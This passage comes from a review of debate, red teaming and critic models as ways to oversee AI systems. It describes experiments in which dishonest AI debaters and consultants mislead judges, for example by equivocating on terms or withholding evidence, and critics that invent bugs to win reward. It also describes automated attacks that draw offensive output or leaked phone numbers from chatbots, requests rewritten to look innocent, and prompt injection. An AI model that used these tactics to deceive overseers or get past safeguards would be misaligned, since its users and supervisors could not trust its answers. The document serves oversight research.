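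Judges who saw only the story and the passages were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent. Those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. When the payment rule encouraged judges to abstain unless they were at least 75 per cent sure, they were right 66.7 per cent of the time without arguments and 64.7 per cent with them. Poor writing probably doesn't explain the result, because two readers who rated a sample of the arguments gave them an average of more than 7 out of 10.

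### Human debaters and a judge who cannot read the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read any of the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, acted as both debaters and judges. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations, and software highlighted the genuine quotations in yellow. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then either stop or continue. The judge lost a small part of the score for each extra round, because debaters who went on long enough would eventually have revealed the whole story.

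Judges were right in 84 per cent of 154 debates and 74 per cent of 96 consultancies. If the two formats were equally good, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy four months after they started collecting debates, and the participants changed over that time. They used partial controls to check that this did not explain the result.

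The main weakness of consultancy was that a dishonest consultant could leave out whatever contradicted the assigned answer. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. In 52 per cent of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence.

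Debate did not have this advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human experts. Judges were right in 78 per cent of its debates and 80 per cent of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges of its consultancies were more accurate when it argued for the wrong answer (87 per cent) than when it argued for the right one (74 per cent). It was also bad at finding evidence. In debates, 35 per cent of the material it quoted was repeated, compared with 3 per cent for human debaters.

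### Model debaters

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) got better results from models. In each of three rounds, both debaters wrote up to 150 words at the same time, while a consultant could write 300. Software compared each quotation with the story, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and marked it as verified or unverified. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

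To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each speech. A second model, which had not seen the story, estimated how persuasive a judge would find each version, and the debater used the one with the highest estimate. In the final test with people, 21 judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions.

The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer in both experiments.

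| Experiment | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Judge reads the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | Not tested | 74% | 84% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | Not tested | 80% | 78% | About 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% or more (estimate) |
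| Khan and colleagues: model debaters, model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The 60 per cent for unaided people comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so it is only roughly comparable with the other figures in its row. The stories are in the public domain and may well be in the models' training data, but a judge that remembered them should have done better than chance, and the unaided models scored 48 per cent.

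Khan and colleagues also tested whether stronger debaters help the judge or just deceive it better. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, made from four models with different amounts of this kind of selection, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 100-point lead should win about 64 per cent of games. Every debater was rated higher when arguing for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and the gap was wider for more persuasive debaters. More persuasive models made the judge more accurate when two copies debated each other, but less accurate when they acted as consultants.

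This is some evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least on QuALITY. But these models were trained to be helpful and honest, which may have made them worse at lying. Khan and colleagues noticed that their debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. They chose QuALITY partly because its long stories contain plausible quotations for both sides, which made concessions less common.

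### Debaters trained by self-play

Selecting the best of 16 speeches only imitates what training might do. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) instead trained a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters to debate.

Arnesen and colleagues began with the judge, because an unusually trusting judge can make consultancy look worse than it is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of research, makes this criticism of Khan and colleagues' experiment, in which the model judge believed the strongest consultants about 90 per cent of the time. Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments, which made it more accurate and its stated probabilities more realistic. They then trained the debater in four steps.

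1. The model learned to imitate earlier debates by people and by GPT-4.
2. Two copies of it debated each other over two turns. Whenever it was the turn of the side being trained, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate continued separately from each.
3. At the end of each branch, the judge gave a probability that the trained side's answer was correct. The average over the branches that followed a speech became that speech's score.
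4. Training made the model more likely to produce the better speech of each pair, with a stronger push when the scores were further apart.

For the last step, Arnesen and colleagues modified a method called direct preference optimisation, which normally takes into account only which of two outputs is better. If two speeches have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, their version sets the target preference for the first speech at 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*r*₁ − *r*₂))). Scores of 0.8 and 0.6 give a target of about 80 per cent, and scores of 0.70 and 0.69 give about 52 per cent. A tiny difference in the judge's opinion therefore has little effect on the debater.

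During this training, judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points, even though the debater was rewarded only for convincing the judge. Consultants trained in a similar way also became more convincing, but judge accuracy did not improve.

After training, debaters quoted 96 per cent more words from the story and consultants quoted about 70 per cent fewer, although the second figure is uncertain. In the trained consultants' second speeches, 98 per cent of the quoted material repeated the first. The debaters' improvement also carried over to GPT-4o, a judge they had not trained with, much more reliably than the consultants' did, apparently because the consultants had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

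### Why the later results differ

Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why they found a benefit and Parrish and colleagues did not. Their own debates had no fixed length, so debaters always had to expect another reply. Their judges could ask questions. The judges also couldn't skim the story, so they had to rely on the debaters.

The later experiments make the last reason the most likely. Khan and colleagues fixed the number of rounds, and their debates worked equally well with or without questions from the judge. Arnesen and colleagues used only two turns and no questions. But in all three experiments with positive results, the judge never saw the story.

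Parrish and colleagues measured what the arguments added by comparing judges who had passages and arguments with judges who had only the same passages. The later experiments instead mainly compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half of the time, or with a judge who had no help. Debate can beat both even if the arguments add nothing to the quotations.

In a smaller test close to the original comparison, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge debates that contained only quotations, only arguments, or both. It was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. They explained that prose gives a dishonest debater more room to mislead, but they kept arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read. Parrish and colleagues had also found that quotations help and that adding arguments to them does not help further, so the negative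 and positive results are more consistent than they first appear.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the benefit extends beyond QuALITY. They took 128 questions from each of nine sets. In three, the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Five others covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, with nothing hidden, and the ninth combined text with images. For the mathematics questions, the judge had to choose between two pieces of code, only one of which gave the right result.

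Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models judged. The table shows how judges did with debate compared with answering alone, without the hidden text.

| Judge | Text hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

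The middle two judges are the most informative about oversight, because Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate made no significant difference compared with the judge answering alone. Debate beat consultancy on both kinds of text task, but consultancy is an easy baseline to beat.

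Khan and colleagues had already seen similar problems. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, debate did worse than the best single-model method on nine of ten standard tests. Debate also brought no improvement when GPT-4 debated and the weaker Claude 2 judged. These results are more disappointing because the debaters tended to concede, and a debater that stops defending a wrong answer makes the judge's job easier.

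A judge that can see the whole question can also ignore the debate and rely on its own knowledge. Kenton and colleagues suspected that ordinary training had prepared their judges to answer questions but not to judge debates. They read 12 logic-puzzle debates in which the strongest judge chose the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even after the honest debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument.

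These results don't prove that debate fails whenever the judge can see everything the debaters can. Arnesen and colleagues point to a preliminary experiment in which GPT-3.5 successfully supervised stronger debaters on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. But more recently, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that debate helped human judges, while the results for weaker models ranged from significant improvements to declines.

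Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. On the tasks with hidden text, it chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and judges were more accurate overall when they heard it alone, as an open consultant, than when an opponent replied. The opponent made judges somewhat less likely to accept correct answers but much more likely to reject wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers may matter more for training, because a judge who accepts a wrong answer rewards the model for defending it.

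Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The effect was clearer on tasks with hidden text than on other tasks. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) modelled its debate experiments on theirs.

### Finding evidence or checking arguments

These results support Elasky and colleagues' suspicion that some of debate's benefit, when the story is hidden from the judge, comes from finding evidence. Any protocol that shows the judge some of the text should do better than an unaided judge, who sees none of it. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) calls the unaided judge a weak baseline for this reason.

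Judges are usually more accurate when they read the text themselves than when they judge a debate about it. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, this was true of every judge, including the weak Gemma 7B. Khan and colleagues' model judges scored 92.5 per cent with the story and 76 per cent with a debate. Debate is meant for cases where the judge can't read or understand everything, so these results aren't a reason to reject it. But they show that the debaters failed to pass on some useful information, or passed it on in a form that the judge couldn't use.

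The amount of text can't be the whole explanation. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, consultants revealed 5.8 per cent of the story on average and debaters only 3.5 per cent, yet judges did better with debate. The researchers suggested that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need less direct evidence. Undisputed claims work the same way in the cat-or-dog game. A simpler explanation is that the judge in a debate gets quotations chosen by both sides.

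Arnesen and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by adding two versions of consultancy. All the versions below include quotations from the story, and the figures are averages over different stages of training.

| What the judge receives | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case for a randomly assigned answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
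| Both cases together, by consultants who have not seen each other's speeches | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can reply to the other | 77% |

Debate's total advantage over ordinary consultancy was nine percentage points, and seven of those appeared even when neither side replied to the other. The judge was also as accurate after one-turn debates, which allowed no replies, as after two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that explicit refutation did not yet seem to affect the judge's decisions. They thought the remaining two points might come from how competition had shaped the debaters during training.

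The bridge example shows why replies may add so little here. Bob wins by quoting the sentence about the flood. That sentence refutes Alice's claim, but it is also the best evidence for Bob's own answer, so he would probably have quoted it without reading her speech. Replies should matter more when the error is in a long chain of reasoning, which an opponent has to see before attacking it.

Khan and colleagues' model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and Kenton and colleagues found that one round worked as well as three. When surveyed, 81 per cent of Khan and colleagues' human judges said they relied mostly on quotations. When those judges reached the wrong verdict in a debate, the most common cause was the honest debater's poor use of the available evidence, which was present in 67 per cent of cases.

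Better debaters might benefit more from replying to each other. Michael and colleagues' judges rated how well debaters engaged with their opponents' arguments on a five-point scale. Human debaters averaged 2.5 and GPT-4 averaged 1.6. Michael and colleagues did not test whether human debaters would have done as well without seeing each other's speeches. Arnesen and colleagues ran that test with a model instead, but it was small and far weaker than current ones. So the evidence that replies hardly matter applies mainly to models that were not very good at replying.

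For those models, most of the measured benefit seems to come from giving the judge evidence for both answers. That could still help someone supervise an AI system that has read thousands of documents, but it is much weaker support for Irving and colleagues' central claim, which is about whether an opponent can expose a lie.

### Beyond a single story

Finding evidence is fairly easy with QuALITY because both debaters have the complete story and the judge knows that the story is the right source. Khan and colleagues left open whether their results would hold for questions that require a much larger body of evidence, such as the scientific literature.

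*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* comes closer to such cases. Its human judges assessed claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had opinions, and the debaters cited real sources. Judge accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent after debates and fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent, after consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by roughly seven percentage points both for judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and for sceptical judges.

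The judges could draw on their own knowledge, so the improvement doesn't depend on hiding a story from them. But a comparison between debate and ordinary consultancy can't show whether the judges benefited from the debaters' replies to each other or just from hearing both sides. The debaters also started with a set of reference sources, so the result is only weak evidence of how well they would have searched for evidence themselves.

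Searching could change the outcome in either direction. An opponent might find a document that exposes a false claim, but both debaters might miss it, as Al Kalbani and colleagues' tools missed many relevant articles. An honest debater who overlooks the decisive article is in a worse position than one who picks a poor quotation from a story, because the judge can't ask about a document that neither side has found.

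## Red teaming the answer, the debater and the protocol

In an ordinary debate, one opponent looks for faults in one answer, and if it misses the decisive fault, the judge will probably never hear of it. Red teaming puts more effort into the search. *STAR* (2024) treats the term as covering many methods, and debate researchers have not agreed on a narrower definition. Irving's phrase "more aggressive" red teaming could mean more attempts, stronger attackers or a wider choice of targets.

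Red teaming can target the answer, the debater or the protocol, and these attacks work quite differently. An attacker can look for questions that make a model give bad answers, question a debater to expose a dishonest argument, or look for a dishonest strategy that wins under the protocol's rules.

### Using one model to attack another

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write test questions for a chatbot. Both the question writer and the chatbot were based on Gopher, the DeepMind model behind GopherCite, and Irving supervised the research. The method has four steps.

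1. The attacking model writes a large number of questions. In the main test it wrote half a million, and its only instruction was the heading "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number 1.
2. The target answers every question.
3. A classifier, which is a smaller model that recognises one kind of failure, flags suspicious answers. In the main test it looked for offensive language.
4. People check the flagged answers.

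The classifier flagged 18,444 of the chatbot's answers, or 3.7 per cent, as offensive, although only about 2.3 per cent of the questions were. Some failures had identifiable causes. One offensive joke, for example, appeared 546 times in the training data. Perez and colleagues also found that 1,709 of the same answers repeated 13 or more consecutive words from the training data. They could aim the attack at a particular problem by changing the heading. When the attacker wrote 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 answers contained a phone number, and some belonged to real people.

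People can do the same work by hand, but on a smaller scale. Anthropic released 38,961 human attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). Humans and models also find different failures. Of the 100 phrases that Perez and colleagues found most often made the chatbot's answers offensive, 37 never appeared in an earlier set of conversations in which paid workers tried to provoke a chatbot.

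Filan asked whether the method depends on having a very good classifier. Irving said it doesn't, because the classifier can raise many false alarms as long as it misses few failures. For example, if 500 of half a million answers are bad, a classifier that catches 95 per cent of the bad answers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the good ones will flag about 50,000 answers, of which 475 are bad. People or a more accurate model can then check the flagged answers. A stricter classifier that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the good answers, but catches only 60 per cent of the bad ones, would leave far fewer to check, about 5,300. But it would miss 200 bad answers, and no later check would find them because only flagged answers are checked. The false alarm rate still matters, because a classifier that flagged every answer would save no work.

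Irving pointed out that an attacker that usually fails to find a problem is still useful, since only its successes matter.

Irving saw an advantage in using Gopher to attack Gopher, because a good attacker needs to know its target and a model attacking itself automatically has the same knowledge and ability. In one example from Perez and colleagues, the attacker asked about someone whose email address the chatbot had memorised. But the attacker and target may share blind spots, as two copies of a model in a debate may, and Irving thought developers would eventually want many different models attacking each other.

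He described the experiment as a very primitive version of the self-play in debate. It was primitive because the target never changed, though Perez and colleagues did train some of the attackers by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for drawing out offensive answers. The most aggressive of these succeeded more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. Once these questions worked, the attacker had no incentive to try other kinds.

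### Sparrow: evidence and attacks in one system

Two months after the interview, Irving's group published a system that had both of his additions but did not use debate. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) trained a chatbot called Sparrow to search the web and follow 23 rules, such as not making threats and not offering financial advice.

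When Sparrow answered a factual question, it could show a passage of up to about 500 characters from a search result. Raters judged 78 per cent of the answers with evidence to be both plausible and supported. For the red teaming, Glaese and colleagues gave each participant one rule and asked them to talk Sparrow into breaking it. Participants judged that Sparrow broke the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations.

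Attacks were more useful when participants targeted a single rule. These participants were more likely to make an earlier chatbot break that rule than participants told only to draw out something harmful. People also agreed more often on whether the chatbot had broken a specific rule than on whether it had said something harmful. The general instruction was still useful, because at least 19 of the 566 conversations that used it revealed kinds of harm that no rule covered.

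Glaese and colleagues also trained Sparrow on attacks, including questions that a language model wrote using Perez and colleagues' method. This reduced rule-breaking, and rewarding Sparrow for following the rules reduced it further.

The evidence sometimes made Sparrow easier to attack. Sparrow did not become more resistant to attack on five rules, including those against stereotypes, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suspected that web search was partly responsible, because it often found convincing support for medical claims or even for stereotypes. They had also collected less training data for these rules, to protect the participants' well-being.

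The two headline figures come from separate tests. Participants who tried to make Sparrow break its rules were not trying to make it cite misleading evidence, and the 78 per cent figure comes from ordinary conversations. Glaese and colleagues said that anyone looking for incorrect answers could easily find them. Sparrow's evidence might therefore be much less reliable against a determined attacker.

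### Training the attacker and the target together

Perez and colleagues suggested training the attacker and the target at the same time, so that the target learns to resist each attack and the attacker has to find new ones. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, did this with a single model that plays both roles.

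1. The model receives a request, which is either harmful or merely resembles a harmful one. As the attacker, it rewrites the request, making a harmful one look innocent or an innocent one look suspicious.
2. The same model, now as the defender, answers the rewritten request. Neither role can see the other's private reasoning.
3. A classifier decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the defender refused to help.
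4. The defender gains points for avoiding harmful answers, refusing harmful requests and answering innocent ones. The attacker gains points when the defender fails at any of these. It also gets a bonus for keeping the original intention of the request.

The innocent requests are there because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues compared joint training with training an attacker against a fixed target. The attacker trained against a fixed target ended up with a few patterns, such as asking for disinformation campaigns, whatever request it started from. Attacks from joint training were 17.8 per cent more diverse in meaning. Across 14 safety tests, joint training also reduced the success rate of attacks on defenders already trained with RLHF by up to 95 per cent. That figure is the best result rather than the average, and the models were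 fairly small, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues also proved that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible request safely. They assumed that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores less than zero. The defender could refuse every request and score zero, so its average score at equilibrium can't be negative. If any request led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could send only that request and make the average negative, so no such request can exist at equilibrium.

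However, "safe" here means the reward model rates the answer as safe, so the guarantee is only as good as the reward model. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium. The hoped-for guarantee in debate has the same two weaknesses, with the judge in place of the reward model.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) contrasts Liu and colleagues' single model with AdvGame, a 2025 method that trains two separate models. The paper's own method gives the attacker some training in advance to prevent the defender from dominating. An attacker that never succeeds has little to learn from, because all of its attempts earn the same low reward.

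*GPT-Red* (2026) describes a system that trains one attacker against several different defenders at once, which is closer to the variety of models that Irving wanted. One of its targets is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working on something else. The attacker earns reward for causing a valid failure, and the defenders earn reward for resisting the attack and still finishing their original task. Both sides improved during training, as the attacker found strategies that worked, the defenders learned to resist them, and the attacker moved on to new ones.

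In all of these systems, the attacker only has to cause a failure that a classifier can recognise. A critic in a debate has to convince a judge that the failure is real, and may learn to do so by misleading the judge.

### Cross-examining a debater

*Writeup*, a 2020 report by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues on experiments at OpenAI, describes a way to attack a debater's argument from inside the debate. In the experiments, people debated difficult physics questions, with one defending the correct answer and the other a wrong one. Dishonest debaters often won by using a term in two senses.

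One debater argued that when air escapes from a bubble in a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If the opponent denied that the iceberg displaces more water, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice, which does displace more as it sinks. If the opponent denied that water would spill, the debater could say that "the iceberg" included the air, in which case displacing more water would raise the water level. Each reply is reasonable, but they use different meanings of "the iceberg". The switch was hard to explain in 250 characters, and judges didn't reliably follow.

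Prime numbers give a simpler example. There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but suppose Alice claims there are five. She says that three lie between 1 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. Because she hasn't said which range includes 5, she can count it in whichever one Bob challenges, giving 2, 3 and 5 for the lower range or 5 and 7 for the upper.

Cross-examination prevents this. Instead of making an argument, Bob may ask a question about something Alice wrote earlier. The system restores a copy of Alice from just after she wrote it, which answers without seeing anything that came later. Bob can ask the question roughly ten times, out of the judge's sight, and show the judge whichever answer helps him most. Here he asks the copy which half the number 5 belongs to.

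| Answer from the copies | What Bob does |
|---|---|
| The lower half | Challenges the upper half, which now contains only 7 |
| The upper half | Challenges the lower half, which now contains only 2 and 3 |
| Both halves | Challenges the total, because Alice has counted 5 twice |
| Sometimes one half, sometimes the other | Shows the judge an answer that contradicts what Alice says now |

The copy must not know about the later debate because Alice's best answer depends on which half Bob attacks. The present Alice knows which half he chose and can pick a convenient definition, but the copy has to answer before he chooses.

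If only one word were ambiguous, Bob could ask Alice to define it before he challenges anything. But a long argument may depend on more definitions than a judge has time to read. Cross-examination lets Bob ask about all of them privately and show the judge only the one that matters. In effect, Alice has to stay consistent with a complete version of her argument, including details she never wrote down. In the mathematical model of debate, cross-examination lets the judge settle questions in the class NEXP, which computer scientists believe is much larger than PSPACE.

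The method makes several assumptions:

- **The system can restore a debater's earlier state and keep the copies from communicating.** This is easy with software but impossible with people.
- **Each debater knows what the other knows.** Bob has to predict which questions will expose a contradiction. Barnes and colleagues expected this to hold for copies of the same model, but two copies that have spent their time preparing opposite cases may know different things.
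- **The judge treats a proven lie as decisive.** Barnes and colleagues told judges to assume that one debater was perfectly honest, so that clear evidence of a lie should lose the debate.
- **An honest debater answers consistently.** If copies of Alice contradict her half of the time, ten questions will almost certainly reveal it. But if an honest debater's copies make a slip in only 5 per cent of their answers, a dishonest opponent who asks ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one to show the judge.

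Dishonest debaters might also exploit the method by avoiding committing to anything, for example by replying that a question is badly framed. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would backfire, since a debater who refuses to say whether a claim is true shouldn't be able to rely on it later. Dishonest debaters might also drag out or confuse the debate until nobody can win.

A more fundamental problem is that a dishonest debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent while agreeing with its own copies. Barnes and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which teammates lose if they choose different moves. All four players are copies of each other and cannot coordinate in secret, so anything that helps one team agree on a move also helps the other team predict it. Barnes and colleagues thought the game might have no equilibrium, in which case training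 could behave strangely or never converge.

For human debaters, Barnes and colleagues suggested two substitutes. In the first, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can return the debate to the earlier round, where the opponent commits to an answer and the debate continues. This requires good faith, because a losing debater could keep returning to earlier rounds. The second uses teams of two, with one member of each team waiting outside. The suspected debater's partner sees only the early part of the debate and answers the same question. The challenger's partner then has to guess which answer came from the person who was outside, and a correct guess wins the debate.

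Readers quickly found problems with the second version, which Barnes and colleagues had not tried. A random guess is right half the time, so a team that expects to lose the debate should always ask for the test. One reader proposed that a debater lose if their partner gives a different answer to a yes-or-no question. But a dishonest team could then ask something so obscure that two honest partners would disagree by chance.

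Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination looked promising in several examples, but this is much weaker evidence than a measured rise in judge accuracy.

### Attacking the rules

Cross-examination was a response to an attack on an earlier set of rules. Barnes and colleagues tried to improve their protocol by repeating the following steps.

1. Run debates and see whether the honest side wins.
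2. If it wins reliably, try harder to break the protocol with more debates, harder questions, attackers from inside and outside the team, or a cash reward for beating it.
3. If the honest side loses, work out exactly why, using examples or theory.
4. Design a rule that fixes the problem without obviously creating another.
5. Turn the rule into something that people can use in a debate, and start again.

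They aimed for judges to choose the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Early on, they stopped comparing judge accuracy with a baseline, because a small improvement wouldn't have shown that honesty has a systematic advantage and took longer to measure. Their first debates fell well short of the target, even when intelligent, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

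The table shows how the rules developed.

| Rules | How dishonest debaters won | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|
| Short statements in free text | They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them or changed the subject | Each round ends with one disputed objection, and the next round deals only with that |
| One side sets out a case and the other attacks it | They divided up the question in a misleading way and then made true claims within that division | Both sides write at the same time, and both have to build a case as well as attack one |
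| Rounds that narrow the dispute | They changed the meaning of a term to suit each challenge | Cross-examination |
| Cross-examination | They used arguments too large for either debater to find the error | Nothing yet, as the problem was still open |

Where the team hadn't settled on a rule, it gave the advantage to the attacker. For example, it had no fixed way to choose which objection the next round would cover, so it let the dishonest debater choose.

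A dishonest debater can win because of a problem with the question rather than the protocol. While preparing dishonest arguments, Barnes and colleagues found that some of their questions were vague enough that a different answer was reasonable. They dropped another question, about the behaviour of slinkies, because videos showed what happens but none of the debaters could explain why. Before blaming the protocol for a dishonest win, somebody has to confirm that the judge was wrong and that the rules caused the error.

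In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to try to beat trained honest debaters. Barnes wanted people who understood the physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed a winning dishonest strategy existed. They were to be as adversarial as possible during the debates but cooperative in working out the rules of the experiment. If the protocol survived a small trial, she planned to involve more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

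Barnes and colleagues recognised that a protocol that worked with human debaters could still fail with superhuman ones, which might find strategies that no person had thought of. A model trained by self-play might also take part in hundreds of thousands of debates, far more than people would, and could discover a dishonest strategy that earns a reward in any of them. Human red teaming is therefore better at showing that a protocol fails than at showing that it works.

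### What red teaming adds to a debate

A debate already contains an attacker, but further red teaming differs from the attack within the debate mainly in who searches for failures, how many attempts they get and who checks the result.

| | Ordinary debate | Red teaming a model | Red teaming a protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches | The opponent | Another model, or a group of people | People or models playing dishonest debaters |
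| Size of the search | One opponent's preparation and a few speeches | Thousands to hundreds of thousands of inputs | Many debates on many questions |
| What they attack | One answer and the argument for it | The model's behaviour over many inputs | The rules |
| Who confirms a failure | The judge | A classifier, then people | Experimenters who know the correct answer |

Debaters could easily search through more options before they speak. Khan and colleagues' debaters chose each speech from 16 drafts, while Perez and colleagues' attacker wrote half a million questions. If Alice submits a computer program and claims that it always works, Bob could run it on a million inputs before he speaks and show the judge the one on which it fails. This would take the judge no extra time, because most of the search happens outside the debate.

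Attacking a model with many inputs also reveals failures that no debate about a single answer would uncover, because a model may answer an ordinary question perfectly and still fail badly on a rare kind of request. If Perez and colleagues' attacker finds no failures, this suggests that failures are rare among the kinds of questions it generated, but it doesn't prove that a particular answer is correct.

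Red teaming a model requires someone or something to recognise a failure when it appears, a limitation that debate is supposed to overcome. It is fairly easy to recognise an insult or a leaked phone number, but much harder to spot a subtle mistake in a long research paper. In such cases, red teaming could find suspicious answers and a debate could help people decide which are wrong.

The two methods could work together on quoted evidence. Filan suggested using red teaming to check whether a model's quotations are misleading, and Irving agreed. Neither described a procedure, but Perez and colleagues' method suggests one. For example, Alice supports her claim that the bridge is safe for 40-tonne lorries by quoting a genuine sentence about the June inspection.

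1. An attacking model searches the engineer's report, and other sources if it has access to them, for passages that might change a reader's mind.
2. Software confirms that each passage is genuine.
3. Another model estimates how likely the claim is to be true, first from Alice's quotation alone and then with each passage added.
4. If a passage lowers the estimate sharply, as the sentence about the August flood would, the system flags Alice's quotation.
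5. A person reads both passages in context and decides whether Alice's quotation was misleading.

Bob might have found the same sentence in a debate. But developers could run this test on thousands of claims, including false ones that Alice has been told to defend. They would then know how often her quotations mislead and on which subjects, and could use the worst cases in training.

The test would raise false alarms, because the attacker can also quote selectively. For example, a quoted sentence about a flood might concern a different bridge. The final check may therefore need several exchanges between the two sides, as Glaese and colleagues expected for quotations taken out of context.

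## Critics that attack a proposed answer, and what training does to them

In the experiments with hidden stories, the debaters argued over two rival answers. That suits multiple-choice questions, but someone who asks an AI system for a computer program usually gets one program and wants to know whether it works. The proposer-critic format fits this case better.

1. The proposer answers the question.
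2. The critic reads the answer and assesses or attacks it.
3. In some versions, the proposer replies, and the critic may speak again.
4. The judge marks the proposer's answer right or wrong.

If Alice proposes a program and Bob is the critic, Bob only has to find an input on which the program fails. He doesn't need an answer of his own.

What a judge can learn from a critic's verdict depends on how the critic is rewarded. A critic that is free to agree can approve a correct program, and the judge learns something from that approval. A critic rewarded only when the judge rejects the program has a reason to object to every program, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that it objects and has to examine the objection itself. But this critic also has a strong reason to keep looking for faults, while one that can safely agree may approve too quickly. If a training rule rewarded both sides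 whenever they agreed, they could learn to agree about everything.

### Critics that help people find mistakes

Critics were trained to help human reviewers before anyone trained them to win debates. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out flaws in summaries. Reviewers who saw its critiques found about 50 per cent more flaws. When the writer of a summary had deliberately planted a flaw, reviewers found it 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without. However, the models could apparently detect some flaws that they failed to put into words, and the researchers saw no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

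In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic to review code. Contractors hid subtle bugs in programs and rated critiques of the code, and the researchers trained the critic to write the kind they preferred. It caught more of the hidden bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program, but it also invented more bugs. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but included more false ones. When reviewers started from the critic's comments and deleted the bad ones, they caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

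In that experiment, the raters knew where the hidden bug was and gave critics lower ratings for inventing others. A critic trained to win debates is instead rewarded based on the judge's verdict, so inventing a bug earns it reward whenever the judge believes the bug is real.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues tested critics that were free to agree with the proposed answer and had not been specially trained to debate. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new grid. The judge could see both the problem and the proposed answer, so the critic had no hidden text to quote.

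Their measure, macro-F1, penalises a judge who approves nearly everything. It is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. The score for correct answers is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted answers that were correct and the share of correct answers that the judge accepted, so it is low if either share is low. The score for wrong answers is calculated the same way from the judge's rejections. If 70 of 100 answers are correct and the judge accepts all 100, the judge is right 70 per cent of the time, but its F1 score is 82 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 41.

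The table compares debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer and nobody criticised it.

| Task | Debater (problems it solves alone) | Judge (problems it solves alone) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
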